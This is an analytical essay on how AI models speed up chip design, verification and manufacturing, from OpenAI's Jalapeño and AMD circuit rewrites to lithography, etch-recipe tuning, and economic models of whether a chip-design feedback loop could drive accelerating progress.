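A model might rewrite a circuit that computes a × b + a × c as a × (b + c), which needs one multiplier instead of two. The two are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but a circuit stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If b is 200 and c is 100, their sum is 300, which doesn't fit in 8 bits and becomes 44. With a = 2, the original gives 600 and the rewrite gives 88. The rewrite is valid only if the designer allows a ninth bit for the sum.

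Random tests can miss such errors when only a few inputs trigger them. An equivalence checker connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds gates that output 1 when the results differ. It then searches mathematically for an input that produces a 1. If it proves that none exists, the rewrite is safe. If it finds one, the model gets a specific example of the error. Multipliers are among the hardest circuits to check this way, and rewrites that change the number of clock cycles need extra care because the two results arrive at different times.

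### Jalapeño and AMD's processors

In November 2026, OpenAI published its most detailed account of such work so far. The company estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced standard-cell area in the Jalapeño chip by about 13% in the vector unit, which performs the same operation on many numbers at once, and 10% in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less cell area and took one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also used 15% less area but still took two cycles. Other savings came from sharing hardware between operations and dividing calculations differently between clock cycles so that the chip stores fewer intermediate results.

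These changes work in manufactured chips, so they are among the best-supported results in this field. They also improved designs that were already good. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) cites an interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that engineers had optimised the components before the models started work. The models then used large amounts of computing to look for better versions.

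OpenAI reports that its work with AMD improved the power, performance and area of circuits for AMD's flagship GPU by up to 14% over heavily optimised versions. AMD has sent some of the changes to the factory and is keeping others for future designs. The company also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in key blocks of its next flagship CPU. OpenAI describes the GPU work as about a year of progress in less than five months.

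The 14% is hard to interpret. It is the best result, not the average. PPA combines power, performance and area, which can't simply be added together, and OpenAI doesn't give the formula. A block that uses 14% less power at the same speed might count as a 14% gain, and so might one that is 5% smaller, 5% faster and 4% more efficient. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* also warns that a 14% gain in a block doesn't mean a 14% faster GPU.

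### From one block to the whole chip

A block's savings in area and power shrink in proportion to its share of the chip, whereas speed follows Amdahl's law. If a block accounts for a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.3 and s = 1.14, this is 1.038. The table shows the overall improvement a 14% gain would produce for some plausible shares. AMD hasn't published the actual shares.

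| Improvement in the block | Block's share | Gain for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 14% less area | 25% of the silicon | 3.5% less silicon |
| 14% less power | 30% of the chip's power | 4.2% less power |
| 14% faster | 30% of the running time | 3.8% faster |
| 14% less area | 25% of silicon that is a fifth of the chip's cost | 0.7% cheaper |

A faster arithmetic block may not speed up the task if the chip is waiting for memory. The last row is small because memory and packaging make up much of an AI chip's cost. Jalapeño's area savings also apply only to standard cells, not to the memory arrays on the chip.

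Performance per dollar has historically doubled every 2.5 years, so a 3.8% gain equals about seven weeks of progress. That is useful, but several blocks would need similar gains before a chip was noticeably better. This is possible because the models can work on many blocks in parallel and a run costs very little compared with developing a chip. Gains from repeated rounds could also add up, although each round starts from a design with less left to improve.

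### Tests on two small processors

OpenAI also tested how well successive models design processors. It used two open-source cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, of the kind found in microcontrollers. In one task, a model received the existing code and had to make the core faster. In the other, it received a written specification and a code template and had to design a core from scratch.

IT之家's *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果* reports that each valid design was scored on how many instructions it could execute per second. This is the average number of instructions per clock cycle, measured on programs the model hadn't seen, multiplied by an estimate of the highest possible clock speed. For example, a core that completes 0.25 instructions per cycle at 400 megahertz executes 100 million per second, while one that completes 0.8 at 200 megahertz executes 160 million. A design scored zero if it failed the correctness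 tests or was more than 16 times as large as the original.

The 9,881 scored runs covered both tasks, both cores and a range of limits on how many tokens a model could process and write. At about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores. On the task of improving PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra did with a similar budget, so progress between closely related models has been fast, at least on this test.

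All five models scored higher when they designed a core from scratch than when they improved the existing one. OpenAI points out that the new designs could leave out features of the originals, such as performance counters and some instructions, that did little for speed in the test. The higher scores therefore don't necessarily mean that designing from scratch leads to better processors.

The area limit was also very loose. A core four times as fast and 15 times as large as the original would do well in the test but deliver only about a quarter of the original's performance per unit of silicon area. The test didn't score power, checked correctness by simulation instead of proof, and estimated clock speeds before physical layout. OpenAI accepts that tighter area limits, a full set of features and timing checks after layout would be closer to real chip design.

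OpenAI and Synopsys plan to train a specialised model, GPT-Synopsys, to use EDA tools as an experienced chip designer would. This could help with the weakest part of the test, because professional tools give much more realistic estimates of speed and power.

### Processors designed from a specification

Automated processor design predates these models. In 2023, Chinese researchers generated a working CPU in under five hours from examples of its inputs and outputs. They had it manufactured on a 65-nanometre process, and it ran Linux. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Researchers Used AI to Design RISC-V CPU in Under 5 Hours* compares its speed to an Intel i486's, a chip from 1989.

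Newer systems start from text. Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that the start-up Verkor gave its agent a 219-word specification, and 12 hours later the agent had produced a complete layout for a small processor called VerCore. The processor runs at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation and performs about as well as a low-end laptop processor from 2011. Verkor used an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process, so the layout would need more work before a factory could make it. The agent's achievement was to complete every step without help, since VerCore has a conventional structure, with five stages that handle one instruction after another.

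Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, has gone further from convention. One of its designs, Redwood, has run on programmable chips, which can imitate a new processor's logic before anyone manufactures it. Running on these chips is stronger evidence that the logic works than a software simulation would be, but it doesn't show how fast or efficient the finished chip would be.

The company's Frostbite, announced in November 2026, has a new instruction set. An ordinary processor works through a list of instructions and uses a lot of hardware to determine which ones can run at the same time. Frostbite instead represents a program as a network of connected nodes and computes by repeatedly replacing pairs of nodes. The pairs never overlap, so the chip can process them in any order or all at once. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*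 gives the example of placing five queens on a small chessboard so that none attacks another. The search takes 3,183 small operations, but the longest chain that must run in order has 262, so on average about 12 can run at once without extra effort by the programmer.

In simulation, a group of four Frostbite units achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core of similar size, averaged over 25 programs. The fairer figure is 3.83 times, the average over the 15 programs that the designers had not used to tune the chip. The advantage ranged from 1.15 times for a simple recursive program to 23 times for an image-processing operation.

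The comparison core was a fairly simple design that Architect Labs says it can't name for legal reasons. Large gains over such a core are less surprising for highly parallel work, which GPUs already do efficiently. There is no comparison with a GPU. The design's clock speed also fell from 800 megahertz in early estimates to 500 as it moved to a physical layout. The agents' original 141-page plan contained so many physically impossible figures that the company deleted it after generating the first RTL.

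### How long Jalapeño took

OpenAI describes Jalapeño as probably the fastest project of its kind. In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI reported that the chip took nine months "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out", but in the summary it described the same period as "from design to production". The summary can't be right, because OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in August.

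"Initial design" is also ambiguous. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* measures the nine months from RTL to tape-out, which would leave out deciding what to build. Jon Peddie Research puts tape-out at roughly 16 months. Roach's (2026) interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, *‘This is how AI should be used’*, puts the time from concept to unveiling at under two years.

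These accounts can all be true if planning began in late 2024, RTL work began in spring 2025, and tape-out came around the start of 2026. Tape-out would then have come about nine months after RTL work began and about 16 months after the project began, leaving time to manufacture the samples OpenAI had in June. On this reading, the project was fast, but the nine-month period covers only a little more than half of the time to tape-out.

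AI's contribution to that speed is less certain. Roach reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time, but Brockman credits the models' optimisation work with saving weeks. If it saved four weeks, development would have taken about ten months without it instead of nine. The models may also have saved time elsewhere, since OpenAI says they shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and checking. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tested the chip, sees the timeline as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but also credits heavy spending, pragmatic choices and a very strong team. Broadcom also brought long experience of turning designs into chips.

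### New architectures or refinements

Nearly all AI contributions that have reached production refine existing designs. AlphaChip arranges blocks that engineers have designed, and the rewritten circuits in Jalapeño and AMD's processors perform the same functions as the originals with fewer or faster gates.

Jalapeño is a new architecture, but its main ideas don't seem to have come from AI. In OpenAI's tests, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at peak throughput, based on the chips' rated power. Savings of 10 to 13% in two units can't explain a gap that large. OpenAI attributes the advantage mainly to moving less data. According to Tom's Hardware, the chip has 64 core slices, each with its own slice of memory, so data can stay close to the circuits that use it. Engineers chose this overall plan, and the models helped them fit more arithmetic into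 it.

OpenAI made the chip's behaviour simple and predictable partly so that AI models could write programs for it. Within two months, its engineers and models had adapted three language models to run well on the chip, none of which were in the original plan. Architectures that are awkward for human programmers might become worth building if AI writes most of the code.

Frostbite is the best candidate for a new processor architecture designed by AI, though its central idea, the interaction net, dates from 1990. The agents chose that idea and developed it into a detailed processor design. Many human architects also revive older ideas, so this goes beyond refinement. The design's value remains unproven until the chip is manufactured and compared with a stronger competitor.

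Verification helps explain why AI refined existing circuits before it designed new processors. An equivalence checker compares a circuit with an existing one, so it can verify a better adder but not a new kind of processor. To verify a new processor, someone has to define its correct behaviour precisely. Architect Labs' agents write their specifications in a formal language that translates into the proof checker Lean, because English leaves too many details open. A proof can then show that the circuit matches its specification, but not that the specified processor is worth making.

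## From finished design to working chips

At tape-out, a chip is still a design file, and turning it into hardware in a data centre takes most of a year. Introducing a new material or manufacturing machine usually takes a decade or more.

### From tape-out to volume production

The factory first needs a mask for each patterned layer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* cites a survey in which producing and shipping a mask took about 7 days for 28-nanometre chips, 13 days at 16 to 20 nanometres and 9 days at 14. Writing the pattern with an electron beam is the slowest step. A newer machine with 262,144 beams takes 10 hours per mask instead of 30.

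Processing the wafers takes much longer. Fabs average 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, and the best manage 0.8. At those speeds, the 80 to 85 layers that the article expected for 7-nanometre chips would take two to four months. These figures predate extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns and so needs fewer passes. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024) cites an estimate that nine EUV steps can replace 34 older ones on a 7-nanometre chip. But chips have also become more complex, and IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture* still gives 80 or more lithography passes for an advanced wafer, so two to four months remains a reasonable estimate.

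Wafers spend much of that time waiting. They travel in lots of 25, and no wafer moves on until the whole lot has finished a step. Lots also queue for machines, which fabs keep busy because they are so expensive. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the processing time, where u is the fraction of time the machine is in use. The wait therefore equals the processing time at 50% use and is nine times as long at 90%.

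Packaging and testing come next. OpenAI's Jalapeño seems to have taken about five months from tape-out to samples, which would leave at most a couple of months for these steps.

The samples usually have faults. Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, reported in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of participants working on custom chips said the first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives earlier figures of 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022, but Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the longer trend is less certain.

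Correcting a fault in the transistors means making new masks and repeating the wafer processing, which adds three to five months by the estimates above. A fault in the wiring can take less time to correct if the fab has kept some half-finished wafers. Avoiding one such correction would save more time than the weeks that OpenAI's president says AI optimisation saved on Jalapeño. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) also found that verification takes about half of project time, so AI that finds faults before tape-out could be more useful than AI that designs faster. The survey shows no overall benefit from AI yet, although chips were becoming more complex as the AI tools spread.

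After making a working chip, the manufacturer still has to test its reliability and raise the yield, the share of chips that work, before mass production. Intel made its first working 45-nanometre processors in January 2007 and scheduled volume production for the second half of that year. The plan for Jalapeño was about a year from tape-out to first deployment.

### Building a factory

When existing fabs are full, making more chips requires building new fabs. This takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to figures from Exyte, a company that builds fabs, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The US figure covers the time from permits and design to the first wafers, according to Semiconductor Digest. A large fab has around 2,000 machines and takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build, equivalent to about 10,000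 people working full time for 20 months.

American projects take longer partly because builders don't work around the clock. Permits also add delay, and CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* cites a finding that they can take 12 to 18 months for larger projects. AI can help with planning, though this does little to speed up pouring concrete or getting a permit. TSMC is exploring a virtual fab in which it can compare arrangements of machines before installing them.

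### Replacing silicon dioxide

New materials take even longer. For decades, a layer of silicon dioxide separated each transistor's gate from the silicon channel below. By 2003 this layer was only 1.2 nanometres thick, about five atoms, and electrons were tunnelling through it. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) describes how Intel replaced the silicon dioxide.

The gate controls the channel through its capacitance. For each unit of area, this is

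C = kε₀/t

where t is the insulator's thickness, ε₀ is a constant of nature, and k is the material's dielectric constant. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4. A material with a k of 20 gives the same capacitance when it is five times as thick, or 6 nanometres instead of 1.2, and far fewer electrons can tunnel through a layer that thick.

Intel studied at least eight candidates, including hafnium dioxide. For two years they all performed poorly, because charge became trapped at uneven surfaces. Engineers solved this with atomic layer deposition, which builds a material one layer of atoms at a time. The resulting transistors still needed too much voltage and switched slowly. Engineers used simulations and experiments to trace these problems to the silicon gate, so Intel also had to replace the gate, using metal. It needed a different metal for each of the two types of transistor and had to add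 the metals late in the process to protect them from high temperatures.

Choosing candidate materials was a small part of the work. An AI search would probably have suggested hafnium dioxide quickly, but Intel already had it on its list. The delays came from interfaces, deposition and compatibility with other steps, which are still hard to predict with learned models. Better simulation might have revealed the problem with the silicon gate sooner. But Intel still needed four more years to reach mass production after it had good transistors in mid-2003.

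### Thirty years of EUV lithography

EUV lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the older method. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine guides it with mirrors in a vacuum. Lasers produce the light by vaporising 50,000 drops of tin a second.

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese company NTT, presented early results on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to a disbelieving audience in 1986. In 1997 Intel led the formation of a consortium that aimed to have an EUV machine ready for factories in 2004. The first products made with EUV appeared in 2019, 22 years after the consortium formed.

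| Stage | New gate insulator | EUV lithography |
|---|---|---|
| Research begins | Late 1990s | 1981 |
| First demonstration | Mid-2003 | 1986 |
| Major industry commitment | Late 2004 | 1997 |
| First test chips | January 2006 | 2008 |
| First processor or production machine | January 2007 | 2013 |
| Mass production | Second half of 2007 | 2019 |

VerWey lists weak light sources, mask defects and contamination of the mirrors among the obstacles to EUV. Engineers also kept finding ways to extend the older method, which made EUV less urgent. The project also needed a lot of money, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed a combined $6 billion to ASML, the Dutch company that is now the only maker of EUV machines. In 2013 ASML shipped what VerWey counts as the first production machine, but ASML dates the first batch orders for a production-ready system to 2016.

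EUV was unusually slow. Applied Materials, which makes manufacturing equipment, puts the typical time from research to high-volume manufacturing at 10 to 15 years.

### Computing the masks

AI and faster computing have already changed how engineers prepare masks. Light spreads as it passes through a mask, so corners come out rounded and the ends of lines shrink. Suppose a line drawn 100 nanometres long prints at 90. Drawing it at 110 might bring the printed line close to 100, but it could also distort its neighbours. Engineers therefore solve an inverse problem like the one for pixelated wireless components, but much larger. They look for the mask whose printed pattern, calculated from the optics and the chemistry of the light-sensitive coating, comes closest to the pattern the designers want. The usual maximum area for one exposure is 26 by 33 millimetres, which contains 8.6 trillion squares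 measuring 10 nanometres on each side.

Conventional software mostly moves the edges of shapes on the mask and adds small features that help those shapes print but don't print themselves. Inverse lithography optimises the whole mask, which often produces curved shapes. NVIDIA points out that researchers described the method two decades ago but couldn't compute accurate masks for whole chips quickly enough.

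NVIDIA's cuLitho software runs these calculations on GPUs. In 2024 tests with TSMC, it was 45 times as fast as the existing process on curved masks and nearly 60 times as fast on rectangular ones. NVIDIA estimated that 350 GPU systems could replace 40,000 CPU systems. Most of the speedup comes from faster hardware and software, not AI. In a newer version, a generative model produces a nearly perfect mask and a physics calculation completes it. NVIDIA says this makes cuLitho twice as fast as before.

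The benefit looks much smaller in production than in tests. NVIDIA (2026) reports that cuLitho gives TSMC a 20 to 50% improvement in cost effectiveness or cycle time over CPUs at the same cost of ownership. This figure is a better guide to TSMC's gain than the test results, which leave out the higher price of GPU systems. For one chip, even cutting a two-week calculation to one night saves less than two weeks. Faster calculation can save more time when engineers are developing a new process and revise masks repeatedly. Better masks can also print finer patterns.

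Engineers still have to write the rules that control the correction software, but language models are starting to help. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives a model process manuals and tools for examining the parts of a layout that print badly. The model edits the rules, runs a commercial program to measure how far each printed edge is from its intended position, and tries again. This loop can run quickly because it doesn't require printing a wafer.

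### Engineers against algorithms

Engineers have to test on real wafers when they tune a manufacturing step. Plasma etching, for example, uses electrically charged gas to remove material, and the result depends on settings such as pressure, power, temperature and gas flow. Engineers call a full set of these settings a recipe. Each test costs more than $1,000, so they usually try only about a hundred of the trillions of possible recipes.

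In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) turned this work into a game. The researchers, from the equipment maker Lam Research, simulated etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Players chose a recipe of 11 settings and received six measurements, such as the hole's width and the etching speed, all of which had to meet a target. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch of recipes. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success, so finding one that worked by random guessing would take about 33,000 attempts and at least $33 million.

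Six process engineers with PhDs played. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. All six improved quickly at first and then struggled to meet every requirement at once.

Their opponents were three versions of Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a surrogate model to the results so far and uses it to predict both the outcome of an untried recipe and the uncertainty of that prediction. The most successful version chose the recipe with the lowest value of

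μ − κσ

where μ is the predicted distance from the target, σ is the uncertainty, and κ sets how much the algorithm favours uncertain recipes. With κ = 1, a recipe predicted at 7 ± 4 scores 3, while one predicted at 5 ± 1 scores 4. The algorithm tries the uncertain recipe because it might turn out to be much better than expected.

Working alone, the algorithms beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 runs. Kanarik and colleagues let one unsuccessful run continue until it reached the target, which cost $739,000. They then had the best engineer start the work and an algorithm finish it, using the engineer's data and a narrower range of settings. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median cost was $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent alone. Handing over earlier gave the algorithm too little guidance, while handing over later wasted money because the engineer was by then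 choosing less useful experiments.

The rules put the algorithms at some disadvantage. After an initial set, the algorithms tested one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while the engineers tested an average of four at a time, at $1,250 each. The algorithms also didn't use the pictures of the hole's shape and started with no knowledge of plasma physics. A current language model has been trained on a great deal of text about etching, so it could probably do more of the early work that needed an expert in 2023.

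### Recipe tuning since 2023

Much of the later research also relies on simulators. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) produced etching recipes and judged them on the same six kinds of measurement, but in simulation because real wafers cost too much. One recipe reached a simulated depth of 2,256 nanometres, just inside the target range of 2,250 to 2,750, so a small error in the simulator could put the real hole outside that range.

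*Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) addresses this weakness by adjusting a physics-based simulator to match a few microscope images of real wafers cut open. A model trained only on data would need many more images, which are expensive because each requires an experiment.

Some evidence also comes from real equipment. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes an automated system that used Bayesian optimisation to tune four settings for growing films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. A researcher then followed rules drawn from its results, changing one setting at a time, and nearly matched the system's best film in 58 runs. Kanarik and colleagues also noted that engineers may not trust recipes they can't explain, and rules that people can use may help with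 that problem. But growing one film with four settings is far simpler than coordinating the hundreds of steps in making a processor.

### Finding defects

The chance that a chip has no defects falls as its area grows. In a simple model, the yield is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. For an 8-square-centimetre chip with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 45%. Halving the defects raises it to 67%, which gives about 50% more working chips from the same wafers. Manufacturers can also rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, so the real gain would be smaller.

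Early detection also saves time. A fault in one of the first layers may not show up until the final tests, months later, and by then the fab may have repeated it on thousands of wafers.

Inspection software can compare an image of a mask with a reference image of how it should look, and NVIDIA describes using deep learning to generate the reference images. TSMC uses vision models to classify defects on wafers, and other models to find which of hundreds of thousands of process measurements help explain unwanted variation. In *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (Kumar, 2026), an executive at the memory maker Micron describes a "huge difference" between AI's results and those of the company's existing inspection system. Neither chipmaker reports the effect on yield in these accounts, so the benefit is hard to judge. Any improvement in yield would increase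 the supply of chips without a new design or another factory.

### What instant design would achieve

AI has so far sped up chip design more than manufacturing. Amdahl's law, which limits how much a faster block can speed up a whole chip, also applies to the development schedule. If a new chip takes 36 months to develop, 12 of them for design, then making design instantaneous would still leave 24 months, so development would be only 1.5 times as fast.

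The table shows the speed-up for a 36-month cycle with different amounts of design work.

| Months of design | Design twice as fast | Design ten times as fast | Instant design | Instant design, other steps twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 24 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 6 |

Design took up a large share of the time spent on Jalapeño. If planning and design took 16 months and the remaining steps took 12, doing both instantly would have made the project 2.3 times as fast. For new materials, the search for candidates is a much smaller share of the time. If a material takes 12 years to reach production and AI eliminates a two-year search, the process is only 1.2 times as fast.

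These ratios can understate the value of faster design, because engineers can use the time saved to explore many more designs and manufacture a better one. They still have to wait months for samples before they can learn from any mistakes the tools missed.

### Could the physical steps shrink?

AI could also shorten the other steps, most obviously by speeding up simulation. Applied Materials reports that some of its process simulations now run up to 35 times as fast, so studies that took a week finish the same day. The memory maker SK hynix is developing surrogate models of etching, and NVIDIA's *Using AI Physics for Technology Computer-Aided Design Simulations* says such models can cut a simulation from hours to milliseconds. If the predictions are accurate enough, engineers can reject most bad recipes without using a wafer.

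Experiments can also run in parallel. A batch of 25 wafers can test up to 25 recipes for one manufacturing step, and a company with enough money can manufacture several versions of a chip at once in case one fails. Robots would help more in construction and research laboratories than in fabs, where automated vehicles already carry wafers along up to 10 kilometres of overhead track.

Waiting may be the easiest delay to reduce. In the simple queueing model, cutting a machine's use from 90% to 50% makes each step, including the wait, five times as fast. But the fab would lose 44% of its output unless it bought more machines. Better scheduling can save some time without reducing output, and TSMC reports productivity gains from it but gives no figure.

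Simulations are still limited by the data behind them. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to keep needing new measurements close to the target, where small interactions between settings matter most. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when one result determines what to try next. Intel, for example, discovered the problem with silicon gates only after making a good insulator. Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. A standard reliability test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and testing more chips at once doesn't shorten it.

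### The installed stock

Even after mass production begins, a better chip increases the world's computing power only as it replaces or adds to the chips already installed. The size of the effect depends on how fast the installed stock is growing.

Epoch AI's figures show that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so companies added at least 1.6 units for every unit that existed at the start. If every new chip had been 30% faster, they would have added 2.08 units instead, and the total would have been 18% higher. If capacity had been growing by only 20% a year, the same improvement would have raised the total by 5%.

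A new design rarely takes over all production in its first year, so the actual effect would be smaller in both cases. The current boom in chip purchases lets better hardware spread unusually quickly. If companies bought fewer chips, improvements would spread more slowly, even if AI designed each generation just as fast.

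## When a loop through hardware sustains itself

Feedback between chips and chip design is older than modern AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips powering better chip design tools. Yet chips improved at a fairly steady rate for decades, so a feedback loop doesn't necessarily cause acceleration. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find and how much extra research each improvement makes possible.

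### The research equation

Economists often describe technological progress with this equation:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the amount of computation a chip performs per dollar. R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, they make progress only 1.7 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

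g = R^λ / A^β

With constant research effort, growth slows as A rises. If β is 0.25, a 16-fold improvement halves the growth rate. Companies can keep growth steady by adding researchers, provided that R^λ grows as fast as A^β. For this, λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A, so

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

This ratio is the returns to research. An r of 2 means that performance doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles.

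Now suppose AI does all the research, and a chip twice as good runs twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. The table shows how long each doubling of performance takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes two years.

| r | First doubling (years) | Second | Third | Fourth |
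|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

When r is 2, infinitely many doublings would take less than seven years in total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, in which AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Physical limits would stop it in practice. The paper is mainly concerned with self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour.

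Full automation doesn't guarantee even that, although Good expected it to cause an intelligence explosion. If r is 0.5, each doubling still takes twice as long as the last.

### Multiplying and adding elasticities

A better chip may not increase research effort in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues account for this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to find its strength, and add the results if several loops return to the same technology. Progress accelerates if a 1% rise in A increases dA/dt by more than 1% in total.

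Hardware has two such loops. In one, the present level of the technology affects how hard the next improvement is, with an elasticity of 1 − β. In the other, better hardware increases research effort with an elasticity of s, and research effort increases the speed of progress with an elasticity of λ. The condition for acceleration is therefore

(1 − β) + sλ > 1

which simplifies to r × s > 1. This product is a convenient measure of the loop's strength. Suppose a 1% better chip leads to 0.8% more computing, and 1% more computing leads to 0.5% more research effort. Then s is 0.4, and an r of 4 gives a strength of 1.6.

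A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress a lot. If outside research effort grows at a rate h, the long-run growth rate of the technology is

g = rh / (1 − rs)

A strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the growth rate, and a strength of 0.2 raises it by a quarter. But this growth depends on the outside effort and would fade if companies stopped adding researchers.

### Returns to research in chips

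The best-known estimate of r for chips comes from economists studying why growth requires more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the working-paper version (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it paid for equipment. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Density doubled about every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of 5.1.

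They assumed λ is 1, which makes β about 0.2. If λ were 0.75, β would be 0.15 and r would be the same, because r is the ratio of the two growth rates. A lower λ would only make any acceleration more gradual.

The result depends on which research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of counting it, some of which used patents to estimate how much of each company's research was about semiconductors.

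| Research counted | Increase, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow definition | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Broad definition, less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow definition | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is probably misleading. The company did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its own growth is weak evidence of how much research the whole industry needed. The other estimates are all far above 1. The same method gives an r of about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole and 0.1 to 0.2 for corn yields. Chips are therefore an unusually good candidate for a self-sustaining loop.

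Computation per dollar matters more to an AI developer than density, though, and it has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a continuous rate of 28%. If research effort kept growing at 6.8% after 2014, this gives an r of about 4, with λ at 1 and β at 0.25. Even that may be too high, because some of the gain came from computing with less precise numbers, which can't continue for long.

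Past feedback from chips to design tools also inflates the estimate of r. Bloom and colleagues converted spending into numbers of researchers, so they counted the productivity researchers gained from faster computers as better returns to research. If that feedback loop had a strength of 0.2, the true r would be a fifth lower than the measured one.

### Research that needs equipment

Better AI can supply more thought, but hardware research also needs wafers, machines and measurements. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the importance of each input from its share of spending. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of the budget.

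Suppose half of the spending on hardware research pays for thought. Doubling the amount of thought increases research effort by a factor of 1.4, so s is 0.5. With an r of 4, the loop's strength falls from 4 to 2. If thought accounted for a quarter of the spending, the strength would be 1. Half is a rough guess, and the right share probably differs between circuit design, where tools can check a result in hours, and process development, where engineers need real wafers to check one.

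The share could also change as AI improves. If a research project splits its time equally between thinking and experiments, making the thinking ten times as fast speeds up the project only 1.8-fold, by Amdahl's law. Thinking's share of the project's time, s, then falls from 0.5 to 0.09. With an r of 4, the loop's strength drops below 1 once thinking is more than three times as fast. The result would be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends when something AI can't speed up becomes the bottleneck.

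Accurate simulations would weaken this bottleneck by replacing some experiments with computing. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) argues that AI makes research in general more capital-intensive, which accelerates the investments that make scientists and engineers more productive. This would help the hardware loop most if the extra capital were computers, since a better chip doesn't make an etching machine or an electron microscope cheaper.

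### Research near a physical limit

The historical estimate of r comes from a period when chips were much further from their physical limits. Conventional chips may now have room for about a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, so future research could yield less.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a factor that reduces the productivity of research as technology approaches a limit:

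(1 − x/X)^b

Here x is the progress so far, X is the limit, and b determines how sharply research gets harder. If each doubling of performance counts as an equal step, the factor effectively adds b/ln H to β, where H is the remaining headroom. With b = 1, research becomes half as productive when half of the remaining doublings are used up, on top of the usual difficulty of finding new ideas.

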